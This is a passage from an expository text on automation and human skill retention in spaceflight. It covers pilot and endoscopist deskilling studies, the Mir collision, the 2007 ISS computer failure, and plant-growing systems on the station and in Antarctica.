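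About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time under autopilot and 7 per cent of the time when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots' performance on the navigation and failure tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered during automated flight. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The results of the Berlin students, who stayed good at diagnosis while checking an adviser's answers, support this idea.

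The study cannot show that the pilots' skills had declined, because nobody had given them the same tests earlier in their careers. A pilot who had always been poor at navigating by beacon would have scored just as badly. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, wrote that extensive use of automation causes pilots to lose some of these skills, but the study's design does not support a claim that strong.

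*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' performance before and after they began to use software that points out suspicious growths in the bowel. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. In examinations done without it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent after, HMP Global Learning Network reported. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

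This is some of the most direct evidence that working with an automatic aid can make experienced people perform worse without it, and it suggests that this can happen within months. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same centres. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the drop could have other causes. Differences in the patients' age and sex do not seem to explain it. The raw figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell to about 0.73 of their earlier value, and the estimate adjusted for age and sex was 0.69.

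By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal that doctors can learn from such software over time.

The endoscopists had not stopped practising either, since they continued to examine patients, but they may have searched differently once they were used to the software pointing things out. That would make their case more like that of the cosmonauts who stopped checking their flow meters than that of the Hull participants who took longer to identify a fault. Such a change is also harder to guard against, because a doctor who overlooks a growth gets no signal that anything has gone wrong.

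### What a refresher would have to refresh

Based on their experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues recommended that pilots learn hand-eye skills thoroughly and then practise them occasionally, but practise cognitive skills more often, however well they learned them at first. This suggests that a crew with little training time should spend more of it on diagnosing faults and recalling procedures than on holding a temperature steady by hand.

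The Hull study examined skills after eight months with no practice, and the Mir simulation examined them with three hours of practice a week. Neither compared different amounts of refresher training, so they cannot show how much a crew needs. Sauer argued that refreshers should maintain good monitoring habits as well as the ability to handle faults. A drill that always begins with an announced fault would not maintain those monitoring habits. Drills could instead include long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, so that astronauts have to decide for themselves what to check.

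According to Barshi and colleagues, people perform better when a test requires the same mental and physical operations as their training. Such skills last well but transfer poorly to different tasks, so an onboard simulator should require the same checks and repairs as the real equipment. Moore and colleagues recommended realistic refresher training in flight, shortly before astronauts have to land or control a vehicle by hand. This suits a planned landing better than a sudden failure, but a crew that had diagnosed a slow fault could rehearse a difficult repair before starting it.

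### The collision with Mir

On 25 June 1997 an uncrewed Progress cargo craft crashed into Mir during a test of the station's manual docking system. Mir's commander was steering the craft from inside the station, using hand controllers and a television picture from a camera on the craft. He had to bring it in from six kilometres away. He had been in orbit for 136 days, and Moore and colleagues cite the collision as a sign that long spaceflights may impair a person's ability to operate equipment.

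The Progress punctured the Spektr module, and air began to leak out of the station. Cables ran through the open hatchway, so the crew had to disconnect or cut them before they could seal off the module. They did this in time to save the station but lost the electricity from Spektr's solar panels. The crew thus completed a manual task on which their air supply depended, minutes after failing to dock the Progress manually.

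The first explanation of the crash blamed the commander. He had realised too late that the craft was approaching too fast, and had then steered the wrong way to avoid the station. Later reviews, which Moore and colleagues summarise, added several causes outside his control. He was chronically short of sleep and had asked to withdraw from a sleep study, but mission control refused. The radar that measured the distance to the craft was off for the final attempt, at mission control's request. Planning and crew training had been inadequate. Ellis, a NASA researcher whom they cite, also thought inadequate visual displays played a significant role.

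Without a reading of distance, a pilot has to judge the approach from how quickly the station grows in the picture. For a distant object, the rate of growth is approximately

growth per second = v / d

where v is the closing speed and d the distance. At three metres per second, the image grows by only 0.1 per cent a second from three kilometres away, which is very hard to see. At 300 metres it grows by 1 per cent a second, but then only 100 seconds remain before impact. These speeds and distances are illustrative, but they show why even a well-practised pilot might have noticed the danger late.

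Skill decay may still have contributed. Any training the commander had received on Earth was at least four and a half months old, slightly longer than the break in the 1971 experiment. After that break, the pilots could still handle the controls but had become worse at mental calculation and at recognising abnormal situations. The commander recognised late that the craft was coming in too fast, which fits this pattern.

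The Mir collision fits other explanations as well as it fits skill loss. Nobody had tested the commander's docking ability just before launch and again just before the collision, so how much he had lost is unknown. "Inadequate training" could also mean that he had never fully learned to dock without radar, much as the pilots of Air France 447 had never learned to fly by hand at high altitude. The missing radar and the lack of sleep are better established as causes, because identifying them does not require guessing what he had forgotten.

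Crews have also taken over successfully. Moore and colleagues mention two more recent flights to the International Space Station on which Soyuz crews switched off a faulty automatic docking system and docked by hand. These crews were at the start of their missions, so their training was recent. Their success is consistent with docking skill fading in orbit, but it may also have helped that they hadn't spent months living on a station and were aboard the craft they were steering.

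## The space station computer failure of June 2007

In June 2007, all six main computers in the Russian part of the International Space Station stopped, although its designers had installed them in threes so that one could take over from another. The Mir commander and the Soyuz crews had trained for the task they took over, docking by hand, but no existing procedure fixed this failure. Two cosmonauts on the station, Fyodor Yurchikhin and Oleg Kotov, got the computers running again within three days by bypassing a circuit with jumper cables. Finding the cause, water in a connector, took several more weeks.

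### What the station lost

Harwood (2007), who kept a running log of the flight for CBS News, describes the two sets of computers. Three "terminal" computers steered the station by firing its Russian thrusters. Three "central" computers ran other equipment, including the Elektron, which makes oxygen, and the Vozdukh, which removes carbon dioxide. Each set needed only one working computer. Individual computers had often stopped before, and when the last one in a set stopped, the system would normally restart itself.

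On Monday 11 June, astronauts from the space shuttle Atlantis attached large new solar panels to the station. On Tuesday a crash left only one computer running in each set. On Wednesday those two stopped as well, and the automatic restart failed.

The station could no longer fire its Russian thrusters. Gyroscopes run by American computers still held it steady, but gyroscopes can absorb only a limited amount of turning force before thrusters have to reset them. The solar panels on the Russian module Zarya stopped following the Sun, and the module lost power until the next day. Controllers switched the Soyuz, the crew's lifeboat, to its own panels and batteries as a precaution. The Elektron was one of the last machines to be restarted and was still off on 21 June, when Yurchikhin planned to restart it.

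### How long the reserves would have lasted

Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007) reported that NASA considered air and water supplies to be in no immediate danger. Harwood adds that the crews still had a way to remove carbon dioxide, and that controllers could command life-support equipment without the failed computers. NASA officials said there was "plenty" of oxygen but did not say how many days it would last.

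The tighter limit was how long Atlantis could stay, because its thrusters could turn the station when the gyroscopes could not. The shuttle's fuel cells made electricity from hydrogen and oxygen, and late on Wednesday it had enough of both for 18 extra hours at the station. Willsey and Bailey's *Space Vehicle Powerdown Philosophies Derived from the Space Shuttle Program* describes how flight controllers gained one day by switching off equipment on the shuttle, and a second by switching off more and borrowing oxygen from the station.

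Harwood writes that Atlantis was due to transfer 40 pounds (about 18 kg) of oxygen to the station but could keep it for its fuel cells. At 0.83 kg per person per day, that oxygen would have lasted the station's three residents about a week. NASA was therefore prepared to give up a week's breathing oxygen for roughly one more day of troubleshooting, which shows that it considered time scarcer than oxygen.

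Accounts of the danger differ. NASA's *Experience Gets the Job Done* states that the crew and station were never in danger. Willsey and Bailey, who were shuttle flight controllers, write that NASA seriously considered having the crew abandon the station before Atlantis left. The push of an undocking shuttle would have set the station turning, and without thrusters it could not have steadied itself. The station's power supply and radio link would then have become unreliable, and it would have been dangerous for the Soyuz to leave.

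Much depended on untested alternatives. Engineers were working out how to fire the thrusters of a docked Progress cargo craft directly from the ground, and how to hand control from the shuttle to the gyroscopes more gently. Bill Gerstenmaier, NASA's head of space operations, said on 14 June that Atlantis could probably leave even with the computers down. Nobody could be sure in June that the gentler handover would work, but it did, and NASA used it on every later shuttle mission.

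### The new solar panels come under suspicion

Engineers first suspected the solar panels because they were the obvious recent change. An unnamed NASA official defends this choice in Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008), recalling that astronauts had attached the new section about a minute before the failure, although Harwood's log puts the first crash on the following day. The panels were also a plausible cause physically, because the American electrical system is grounded to the station's metal structure and the Russian system is not, so adding a large piece of metal that moves through the Earth's magnetic field could change the voltage between the two systems. Engineers also knew that the computers were sensitive to electrical noise (small unwanted fluctuations in the power supply).

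On Thursday 14 June, Russian engineers cut off American power and tried again to start the computers. Three of the six came back, but the problems continued and the engineers shut the three down. That night Kotov and two American astronauts measured the power from the new panels with an oscilloscope. According to NASASpaceflight's *Teamwork, Expertise and Confidence* (2007), engineers on the ground found no noise in the power. Early on Friday the computers again failed to start properly, this time with the American supply physically disconnected.

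These tests ruled out continuing interference from the new panels, but they could not rule out that an earlier surge had damaged something. Astronomy's *ISS solar array crashed computers* (2007) reported that the president of Energia, the Russian manufacturer, was claiming this had happened.

Russian engineers then suspected that a protective circuit in the computers' power supplies was tripping when it should not. The circuit cuts the power if the incoming electricity strays outside narrow limits. On Friday the engineers sent up a procedure for bypassing it. Yurchikhin and Kotov removed a connector from the back of each of four computers and inserted a jumper, and all four started. The engineers believed that the other two had broken power supplies and left them alone. On Saturday the cosmonauts tried jumpers on those as well, and both started.

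The repair worked before anyone understood the fault. On Saturday NASA's station manager, Mike Suffredini, still thought the growing station was interacting differently with the electrically charged gas it flies through. On 21 June, two days after Atlantis had left, the cosmonauts removed the jumpers from two reserve computers while the other four kept running, and the two would not start. This easy, safe test showed that the fault was still there.

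### Water behind the panel

IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), which draws on internal NASA reports, describes how Yurchikhin and Kotov took apart the boxes and cables over the following weeks, sometimes with help from their American crewmate, Clayton Anderson. The cosmonauts found the fault, which instruments had not located, by looking and touching. The connector pins of the power-monitoring device they had bypassed were wet and corroded. Further checks showed that several wires in its cable had failed and that one had short-circuited.

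The water had probably come from a nearby dehumidifier, which was malfunctioning and released a surge of water vapour each time it switched on and off. Its cold air sometimes chilled the cables enough for the vapour to condense on them. A dehumidifier is life-support equipment, so its fault had probably disabled the computers that controlled other life-support machines.

In August the crew replaced the damaged equipment while another shuttle held the station steady. They found drops of water and mould behind the old unit. One of the new cables was about 40 centimetres too short, so they inspected the old cable, saw no corrosion and kept it. They made a thermal barrier from a spare reference book and grey tape, and then removed the jumpers.

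### How one wire switched off the backups

The protective device sent the computers a "power off" command when it detected an electrical surge too strong for the ordinary filters. IEEE Spectrum reports that a single command line ran to all three supposedly independent processing units, so one short circuit could switch off all of them. A Space.com report, *Engineers Close in on Source of ISS Computer Crash*, adds that the suspect electronics box and cables fed the whole six-computer network. The jumpers worked because they blocked the false command. They also left the computers unprotected against a real surge, though the clean oscilloscope readings made that risk easier to accept.

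Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components that are meant to back each other up. Suppose that each of three computers has a probability p of failing during some period, independently of the others, and that a shared line has a probability c of disabling them all. If both are small, the probability of losing all three is roughly

p³ + c

If p is 1 in 100 and c is 1 in 1,000, independent failures will stop all three computers one time in a million, while the shared line will do so one time in a thousand. A fourth computer would make independent failure of every computer a hundred times less likely but would not change the risk from the shared line. These figures are illustrative, but they show why adding more computers does little when they all share a weak point. The shared line also prevented the automatic restart, since a computer cannot restart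 without power.

Confidence in the backups may have misdirected the diagnosis. Suffredini reasoned that six computers would not all have hardware failures at once, so something in their environment or power source must have changed. He was right to look for a common cause, but it was a wire inside the system.

The gyroscopes were a better backup because they ran on American computers and kept working throughout. A second control system of a different design is less likely to share a fault with the first, though it costs more and the crew has to learn it too.

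Giving each Russian computer its own monitor and power-off line would also have helped. The lines would have needed different routes, because three cables passing the same leaking dehumidifier could all have got wet. A single short would then probably have stopped only one computer, which the crew could have replaced without urgency. The automatic recovery failed and a manual repair succeeded, so the failure is evidence for keeping people able to intervene. It is also evidence for designing backups so that people need to intervene less often.

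### What the cosmonauts and the engineers each contributed

As in most repairs on the station, people on the ground did most of the thinking. Engineers in Moscow and Houston proposed the causes, read the data, sent the restart commands and decided when a computer was fit to control equipment again. The European Space Agency had supplied the computers, and ESA's *International Space Station* (2007) describes a team of experts from the agency and European industry who joined the effort. Meanwhile, other controllers were finding ways to keep Atlantis at the station longer.

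The crew could reach the equipment, so they measured the power, described the error messages flashing on the computers and fitted the jumpers. Yurchikhin later said that the solution was simple but that "we had to know where to put it", and called the crew the last link in a long chain.

The cosmonauts did more of the reasoning during the inspection that followed. No sensor had detected the damp, so a person had to open the equipment and recognise corrosion. They also judged that the old cable was sound. This took practical competence that even an expert watching the data in Moscow could not supply. The episode provides no evidence about skill decay, because the repair was new to everyone.

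### The same failure on the way to Mars

A long signal delay would have slowed this diagnosis less than one might expect, because the Russian engineers were already working with long gaps between contacts. Without communications satellites of their own, they could exchange data with the station only while it passed over Russian ground stations. On Wednesday evening they had to wait until early Thursday for the next contact. After that they often tried something on one pass and followed it up on the next, about an hour and a half later. Near Mars, a question and its answer would take at most about 44 minutes.

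Those passes allowed live conversation, and Houston could also talk to the crew between them. But written instructions would have been enough for measuring the power, fitting the jumpers, removing two of them as a test and opening the boxes. The Friday restart relied more on a live link. *Station computers brought to life after impromptu repair* (Harwood, 2007) reports that a controller told Yurchikhin when to switch on the power and, moments later, confirmed from the diagnostic data that it was working. A Mars crew would have to read that data themselves.

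The absence of a shuttle would matter more. If a Mars craft lost its thrusters and its gyroscopes reached their limit, it could no longer keep its solar panels facing the Sun or its antenna facing Earth. The crew might lose contact with the experts before anyone had worked out what to do. A craft with gyroscopes and a separate working computer to run them would probably take longer to reach that limit than the station would, because between planets there is no air drag and hardly any uneven pull of gravity to turn it.

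New parts could not reach a craft on its way to Mars either. But the repair does not support IEEE Spectrum's conclusion that the failure would probably have been fatal there because only nearby supplies and support saved the station. The jumpers restored all six computers without any replacement parts from Earth, and the station ran on them for weeks. A Mars crew could have done the same if they had found the right circuit in time. To find it alone, they would have needed the wiring diagrams and a reason to suspect the device meant to protect the computers.

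## Growing plants in orbit: an astronaut gardener and an automatic chamber

When the cosmonauts fitted a jumper to one of the station's computers in 2007, they could tell whether it had worked by whether the computer started. Plants are harder to judge, because they decline over days or weeks and a treatment may take a week to show any effect. Crews on the International Space Station have grown small crops in two kinds of equipment. Veggie is a simple unit that an astronaut waters by hand. The Advanced Plant Habitat regulates water, light and air automatically, under the direction of engineers in Florida.

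### The zinnias in Veggie

Veggie, short for Vegetable Production System, is a panel of LED lights above a growing area of about 0.2 square metres. An enclosure separates the plants from the crew's quarters, but *Transposon sequencing reveals Burkholderia gene fitness in a spaceflight-relevant plant-pathogen interaction* reports that the plants share the cabin's air and get their water from the station's drinking-water dispenser. The only controls over the plants' surroundings are the lights and a fan. The plants root in "pillows", small bags with white wicks that hold the seeds.

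The first lettuce crop, in 2014, lost two plants to drought. The second did well after the team on Earth adjusted the watering. To prepare for growing tomatoes, the team then chose zinnias, which are more sensitive to their surroundings and take 60 to 80 days to grow. *How mold on space station flowers is helping get us to Mars* (Hobson, 2016) gives NASA's account of what followed.

Astronaut Kjell Lindgren started the zinnias on 16 November 2015. A little over two weeks later, he noticed water seeping out of some of the wicks. The water partly engulfed three plants. Within ten days, scientists saw drops of water at the leaf tips, a sign of very humid air, and leaves curling sharply downwards, which can mean flooded roots. They concluded that too little air was moving through the unit and decided to switch the fan from low to high. An unplanned spacewalk in mid-December postponed the change,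 and leaf tissue began to die.

At 3.45 am on 22 December, a phone call woke Veggie's project manager, Trent Smith, with the news that the plants had gone mouldy. Within four hours his team had written new instructions and sent them to Scott Kelly, who had taken over the plants when Lindgren returned to Earth. Kelly put on a dust mask, cut away the mouldy tissue and wiped down the surfaces, while the fan ran on high to dry the unit.

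By 24 December the plants were too dry. When Kelly told the ground team, he learned that the next watering was due on 27 December, which he thought would be too late. He argued that a crew growing food on the way to Mars would decide for itself when to water, as he did with the grass in his backyard. Smith's team agreed and gave him a one-page guide instead of the usual many pages of procedure, leaving the decisions to him. Two of the stressed plants died soon afterwards, but the other two recovered. Petals were beginning to show by 12 January, and on 16 January Kelly shared photographs of a zinnia in bloom.

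NASA's *First Flower Grown in Space Station's Veggie Facility* calls this "autonomous gardening". "Autonomous" describes the astronaut, who worked without instructions from Earth but used equipment that was no more automatic than before.

The mould appeared about three weeks after the first sighting of seeping water. According to *How This Flower Was Saved From Space Station Mold* (Howell, 2016), the ground team knew about the excess water but could not get the instruction to dry the plants through the station's operations in time. A signal delay of 44 minutes would have added almost nothing to those three weeks. A crew with the authority to turn up the fan could have acted sooner, even in Earth orbit, although it would still have needed time for the spacewalk.

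Urbaniak, Massa and colleagues (2018), in *Draft Genome Sequences of Two Fusarium oxysporum Isolates*, identified a fungus from the infected plants that causes disease in many crops. Accounts of the original fault differ. Hummerick, Khodadad and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Characterization of Microbial Communities on Multi-Species Leafy Greens*, write that the infection followed a ventilation failure that raised the humidity. Hobson describes a fan on its low setting and mentions no breakdown. If the fan was only set too low, it didn't need repair, just someone to notice and turn it up.

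### What Kelly could see and a timetable could not

A watering timetable works only while conditions stay as the person who wrote it expected. The time a plant can go without water is roughly

days until dry = usable water in the pillow / water lost per day

If a plant pillow held 60 millilitres of water and lost 10 a day, the water would last six days. If a faster fan doubled the loss, the water would last three days, and watering scheduled for the slower fan would come three days late. These figures are illustrative, but the zinnias had just gone through a change of this kind.

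Kelly judged by the actual condition of the plants. Scientists on Earth could examine photographs, but he could look at the plants at any time and from any side, touch the leaves, and compare them with how they had looked the day before. He had also tended the lettuce a few months earlier. Hobson does not record which signs convinced him.

The leaves alone might have misled the astronaut, because a plant can droop from too much water or too little. Earlier in December, drooping leaves had been a sign of flooding. Someone who knew that the fan had been running on high and saw no free water had good reason to suspect drought. Diagnosing a scrubber takes the same kind of reasoning, but the gardener has no list of faults to choose from and no reading that confirms the answer.

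A moisture sensor in each pillow could also have detected the drying, perhaps before Kelly did. The episode therefore supports using feedback instead of a fixed timetable more strongly than it supports using people instead of machines. Kelly still had an advantage over sensors because he could use several kinds of evidence at once, including some that nobody had thought to install a sensor for.

### Two surviving plants

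Although the zinnias flowered, Kelly's decisions may not have saved the crop. Before he took charge, he had cut away the mouldy tissue on the ground team's instructions, and the fan had dried the unit. Either change might have been enough to save the stronger plants. No comparison group of zinnias stayed on the old timetable, so nobody knows what waiting until 27 December would have done.

Chance could also explain the result. If each of the four remaining plants had a 50 per cent chance of surviving whatever Kelly did, two or more would survive 69 per cent of the time. With a 25 per cent chance each, two or more would still survive about 26 per cent of the time. Plants in the same unit share air and fungi, so their survival is not independent, which makes two survivors even weaker evidence that Kelly's actions helped.

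The case shows that an astronaut with some experience and a page of advice could look after a sensitive plant for several weeks without daily instructions. Hobson reports that Smith's team had already hoped to move toward this approach. A fair test would need matching plants tended on a timetable, with several crops grown each way.

### A chamber run from Florida

The Advanced Plant Habitat has about the same growing area as Veggie but is fully enclosed. *Hardware Validation of the Advanced Plant Habitat on ISS* (Monje, Richards and colleagues, 2020) describes its first test with plants, in early 2018. The chamber controls temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, air speed and the colour and strength of the light. It also removes ethylene, a gas plants give off that can age them early.

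A separate feedback loop controls watering in each quarter of the growing area. The roots grow in a bed of porous clay granules with ceramic tubes running through it. The system first saturates the clay and then drains it to the desired level. A pressure sensor measures the clay's suction on the water, which increases as the clay dries, and the controller adds or removes water to keep the suction at its set point. Each quarter also has two moisture sensors that are not part of the loop, so people can use them to check it. Water that evaporates from the leaves condenses and returns to a reservoir.

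A central computer runs all these subsystems on a daily programme of settings that researchers upload from Earth. This is a small-scale version of the supervisory control that NASA once wanted for the station's air and water machines. Faults are handled much less automatically, because people in Florida read the data and decide what has gone wrong.

Astronauts assemble the chamber, fill its reservoirs, insert the planted root module, connect its water lines and sensors, take samples, harvest the plants and do periodic maintenance. Monje and colleagues call the crew's involvement minimal but do not say how many hours it took. *Integrating resource utilization and bioregenerative life support systems for sustainable space exploration*, a 2026 review, describes the chamber as having "fully automated planting and watering". The planting was not automatic in 2018, because people had glued the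 seeds in place by hand before launch.

The chamber can also measure something that no gardener could see. When the controller stops adding carbon dioxide, the plants draw the level down, and the speed of the fall shows how fast they are photosynthesising. In the test the plants had about 0.1 square metres of wheat among them and 100 litres of air. Wheat that absorbs 20 micromoles (millionths of a mole) per square metre per second would take up 2 micromoles a second from that area. The air contains about 4.1 moles of gas, so lowering its carbon dioxide from 2,000 to 1,500 parts per million means removing about 2,060 micromoles:

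2,060 / 2 ≈ 1,030 seconds ≈ 17 minutes

If the same plants took half an hour the next day, something would be wrong. Someone would still have to look, because the measurement would not show whether the cause was drought, disease or a weak lamp, and one sick plant among many healthy ones would barely change it.

### What went wrong in the automatic chamber

The test used wheat and *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that biologists often study. Only 58 per cent of the *Arabidopsis* plants survived, compared with 80 per cent in early ground tests. Monje and colleagues give two reasons. The team planted two seeds in each position instead of the usual five, because no crew time had been set aside for thinning seedlings. The water had also spread unevenly through the clay, or there had been too much of it, because liquid moves differently in weightlessness.

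The second problem arose even though the watering was automatic. A controller can hold a reading at its set point while the clay a few centimetres away is much wetter or drier. The research team for the next experiment, rather than the astronauts, dealt with the problem during preparations, so the knowledge of what had gone wrong and how to fix it stayed on Earth. NASA has since used the chamber to study watering directly in Plant Habitat-07, growing red romaine lettuce at different water levels to see how the plants and their microbes responded.

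An astronaut who works with this chamber practises connecting, refilling, cleaning and harvesting. She never has to decide when a plant needs water, so she gets little practice at it. Astronauts who use Veggie have more to do, but until Christmas Eve 2015 much of that was following instructions. Nobody has tested how well astronauts can diagnose a sick plant before and after a stay on the station, so any difference in what they learn from the two designs is inferred from the tasks.

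The chamber could help settle the question because it has a manual mode and waters each quarter separately. An astronaut could water two quarters by her own judgement while the controller watered the other two, with the same crop, light and air. Repeating this over several crops would give her practice and provide the comparison group that the zinnias lacked.

### Watering roots in weightlessness

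Neither design would be easy to enlarge. The clay in the Advanced Plant Habitat weighs about 4 kilograms per experiment and can be used only once. NASA's *eXposed Root On-Orbit Test System (XROOTS) Tech Demo* lists mass, maintenance and cleaning among the reasons growing plants in solid particles scales badly in space. Engineers are therefore trying to grow plants without the particles, using hydroponics, in which a nutrient solution covers some or all of the roots, and aeroponics, in which a pump sprays or mists roots that hang in air.

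Roots need oxygen as well as water. On Earth, gravity supplies both with little effort from the grower, because water runs along the bottom of a channel, air stays above it and bubbles rise out. In orbit a channel has no bottom. Surface tension, the force that pulls a drop into a ball, decides where the water goes. The size at which gravity begins to outweigh surface tension is roughly the capillary length:

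capillary length = √(σ / (ρ × g))

where σ is the surface tension, ρ the density of the liquid and g the strength of gravity. For a typical nutrient solution, σ is about 0.064 newtons per metre and ρ about 1,010 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives 2.5 millimetres on Earth. At a millionth of Earth's gravity, the length is 2.5 metres. In any channel that would fit in a spacecraft, the water therefore clings to walls and roots, and bubbles stay where they are.

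Water does not drain in orbit, and *Mycoponics* notes that it can starve roots of oxygen. Warm air does not rise either, so the air around a leaf stays still unless a fan moves it. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* links this loss of natural circulation to poor exchange of heat and gases at the leaves, which helps explain why one fan setting mattered so much to the zinnias. Growers on Earth keep potatoes and other tubers in air above the wet roots. *Design of a Module for Cultivation of Tuberous Plants in Microgravity* notes that this is hard to do when liquid and gas do not separate by themselves.

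One solution is to use surface tension in place of gravity. *The Plant Water Management Experiments 5 and 6 on ISS* (Weislogel, Torres and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2024 with a narrow, wedge-shaped channel. Liquid settles into the sharp edge, and bubbles move towards the open side, where they merge and escape. Other parts add air to the water, remove surplus bubbles and catch stray drops. Roots that were dense enough helped by trapping bubbles and making them merge.

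The tests used artificial roots and replaced the nutrient solution with fruit punch, which flows in nearly the same way and is safe to handle in an open cabin. Each test had to end within 48 hours because microbes might grow in the liquid. The tests therefore provided much information about bubbles but have not yet shown whether a living crop would keep the channel clear for three months. NASA's *How Do You Water Plants in Space?* describes plans for tests with real plants, particular crops and more automation.

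For now the work is manual. Astronauts assembled the equipment on a workbench, set the pump with a dial and adjusted the valves. NASA reports that Kate Rubins nearly doubled the scientific return of an earlier round by drawing on her experience handling liquids in the laboratory. NASA does not explain how it measured this, but the result is a rare hint that a practical skill from Earth remains useful in orbit, where liquids behave strangely. If engineers automate the equipment, later crews will have less reason to learn how it behaves.

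### XROOTS: a failed valve and a full harvest

XROOTS, the eXposed Root On-Orbit Test System, grew plants without soil or clay. Astronauts installed it under Veggie's lights in 2022. It had four root chambers and could spray the roots, flood and drain them, or do both. *Microbial community characterization of multi-crop growouts in the XROOTS aeroponic–hydroponic system* (Khodadad, Spern and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the plants that came back to Earth.

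The designers meant the system to save crew time, but a valve malfunctioned, and an astronaut had to help recover the nutrient solution every third day. That would come to about 28 interventions over the 84 days the tomatoes and peas took to fruit. This workaround allowed the rest of the process to continue automatically. It also gave the crew regular contact with the equipment, which they would not have had if the valve had worked.

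The first crop produced no plants to harvest, but the team used it to improve how they delivered and recovered the liquid. The next three crops succeeded, with lettuce, mustard greens, radishes, wheat, peas and tomatoes. Khodadad and colleagues had no matching plants on the ground, so they could not tell how the crops would have done with gravity. Their tests for common food-poisoning bacteria were negative.

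Disease was harder to interpret. *Fusarium*, the type of fungus that had infected the zinnias, was present in most of the XROOTS plants, but none showed visible disease from it. A second fungus, which causes powdery mildew, left signs on one wheat plant, and genetic tests also found it in the healthy-looking tomatoes and peas growing alongside. Laboratory tests can thus find a threat that a gardener would miss, but a plant that tests positive may not be ill. Discarding every plant with *Fusarium* would have removed most of the crop.

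Helpful bacteria might control such fungi, and Khodadad and colleagues found some candidates. The *Burkholderia* study tested another bacterium from the station against a tomato strain of *Fusarium*. The bacterium survived around the roots but did not attack the fungus directly. For now, it remains important to detect and remove sick plants early, which requires a person or a machine to inspect the crop.

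### Salad and survival

None of these crops kept anyone alive. Wheat in a study on the ground absorbed about 20 micromoles of carbon dioxide per square metre per second when it was 25 days old, and plants release roughly one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide they absorb. With the lights on for 20 hours a day, or 72,000 seconds, a chamber of 0.2 square metres full of such wheat would produce

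20 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.2 × 72,000 ≈ 0.29 moles ≈ 9 grams of oxygen a day

before subtracting what the plants use in the dark. One person needs 830 grams. The chamber would supply about 16 minutes of breathing a day, and if its plants died, the station's machines would not notice the difference.

Salad crops are good for learning because the astronaut can make a wrong decision, watch what happens and try again while stored food and machines cover everything the crew needs. But she learns horticultural judgement only if she makes the decisions herself. When NASA trusted Kelly with the zinnias, it would have lost little even if they had all died.

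A crop the crew depended on would have to be more reliable than XROOTS, where a first attempt with no harvest was acceptable. If a crop that took 84 days to grow supplied all the food for four people and failed just before harvest, they would need about 210 kilograms of stored food to last until the next one, at 0.62 kilograms per person per day. Dividing the plants among several chambers would not help if a shared air or water supply spread the same fungus to all of them, much as one command line had switched off all six Russian computers.

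At the wheat's rate of photosynthesis, producing oxygen for four people would take about 72 square metres of plants, 360 times the area of Veggie. If each Veggie-sized area needed five minutes of care a day, gardening would take the crew a combined 30 hours a day. Machines would have to do most of the watering and inspection, as they already do in some experimental greenhouses on Earth. The crew could still examine the plants that the machines classified as sick, along with a sample of those classified as healthy.

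## Automated greenhouses and sealed habitats on Earth

The space station's plant chambers are small enough for one astronaut to look after between other jobs, and if a crop fails, the crew only goes without salad. Supplying a whole crew with food and oxygen would take a growing area hundreds of times larger. Nobody has built one that size in space, but engineers on Earth have tested parts of the problem by running greenhouses with few or no trained growers on site and by sealing people into habitats whose air depended on plants.

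### Vegetables in Antarctica, experts in Bremen

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and its partners built the EDEN ISS greenhouse into two shipping containers and set it up in Antarctica in early 2018, 400 metres from Germany's Neumayer Station III. Despite its name, it never went to the International Space Station. The greenhouse ran through four winters, until February 2022, according to *The EDEN ISS mobile test facility microbiome changes by cleaning*. DLR's *From Antarctica to 'the Moon'* (2023) puts the total harvest at more than a tonne of vegetables, salad and herbs.

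*Biomass Production of the EDEN ISS Space Greenhouse in Antarctica* (Zabel, Zeidler and colleagues, 2020) describes a greenhouse where the roots hung in closed trays and pumps automatically sprayed them with nutrient solution for 30 seconds every six minutes. Controllers mixed the solution, corrected its acidity and regulated temperature, humidity and light. People did the sowing, transplanting, pruning, harvesting and cleaning.

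A control room at DLR in Bremen could operate every system in the greenhouse by satellite. *Crew time and workload in the EDEN ISS greenhouse in Antarctica* (Zeidler, Woeckner and colleagues, 2021) describes how the work was divided. Staff in Bremen checked the sensor readings and daily photographs, adjusted the set points, planned the sowing and harvesting, and wrote the procedures. When something went wrong, software emailed both teams. The Bremen team studied the data, someone in Antarctica went to look, and the Bremen team then wrote a repair procedure, which the people on site carried out. The space station operates in much the same way.

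In the first three seasons, people with very different amounts of training ran the greenhouse.

| Season | Operators on site | Their preparation | Harvest | Length | Harvest per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One DLR specialist | Expert in the equipment, trained in plant care | 268 kg | 286 days | 0.94 kg |
| 2019 | Five station staff | Three days, without practical work on plants | 110 kg | 209 days | 0.53 kg |
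| 2020 | The winter crew of nine | Nine days, including sowing, transplanting and harvesting | 324 kg | 355 days | 0.91 kg |

The 2020 crew had no horticultural background and did this work on top of their normal jobs, yet they harvested almost as much per day as the specialist had. Vrakking, Schubert and colleagues list the crew's handicaps in their report on that season, *EDEN ISS*: some of the new crop varieties yielded little, nutrient salts ran short in October and November, and seeds that had arrived in December 2017 germinated much less well than before. The seed problem matters for a Mars crew, whose seeds would have to last about as long.

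Factors other than the extra training may also have contributed to the improvement over 2019. The 2020 crew took over a greenhouse full of growing plants and had more people to share the work. The 2019 operators started with empty trays in May, and a short season especially limits the yield of tomatoes and cucumbers, which grow for weeks before bearing fruit. The operators also reduced the number of plants in October to prepare for the summer.

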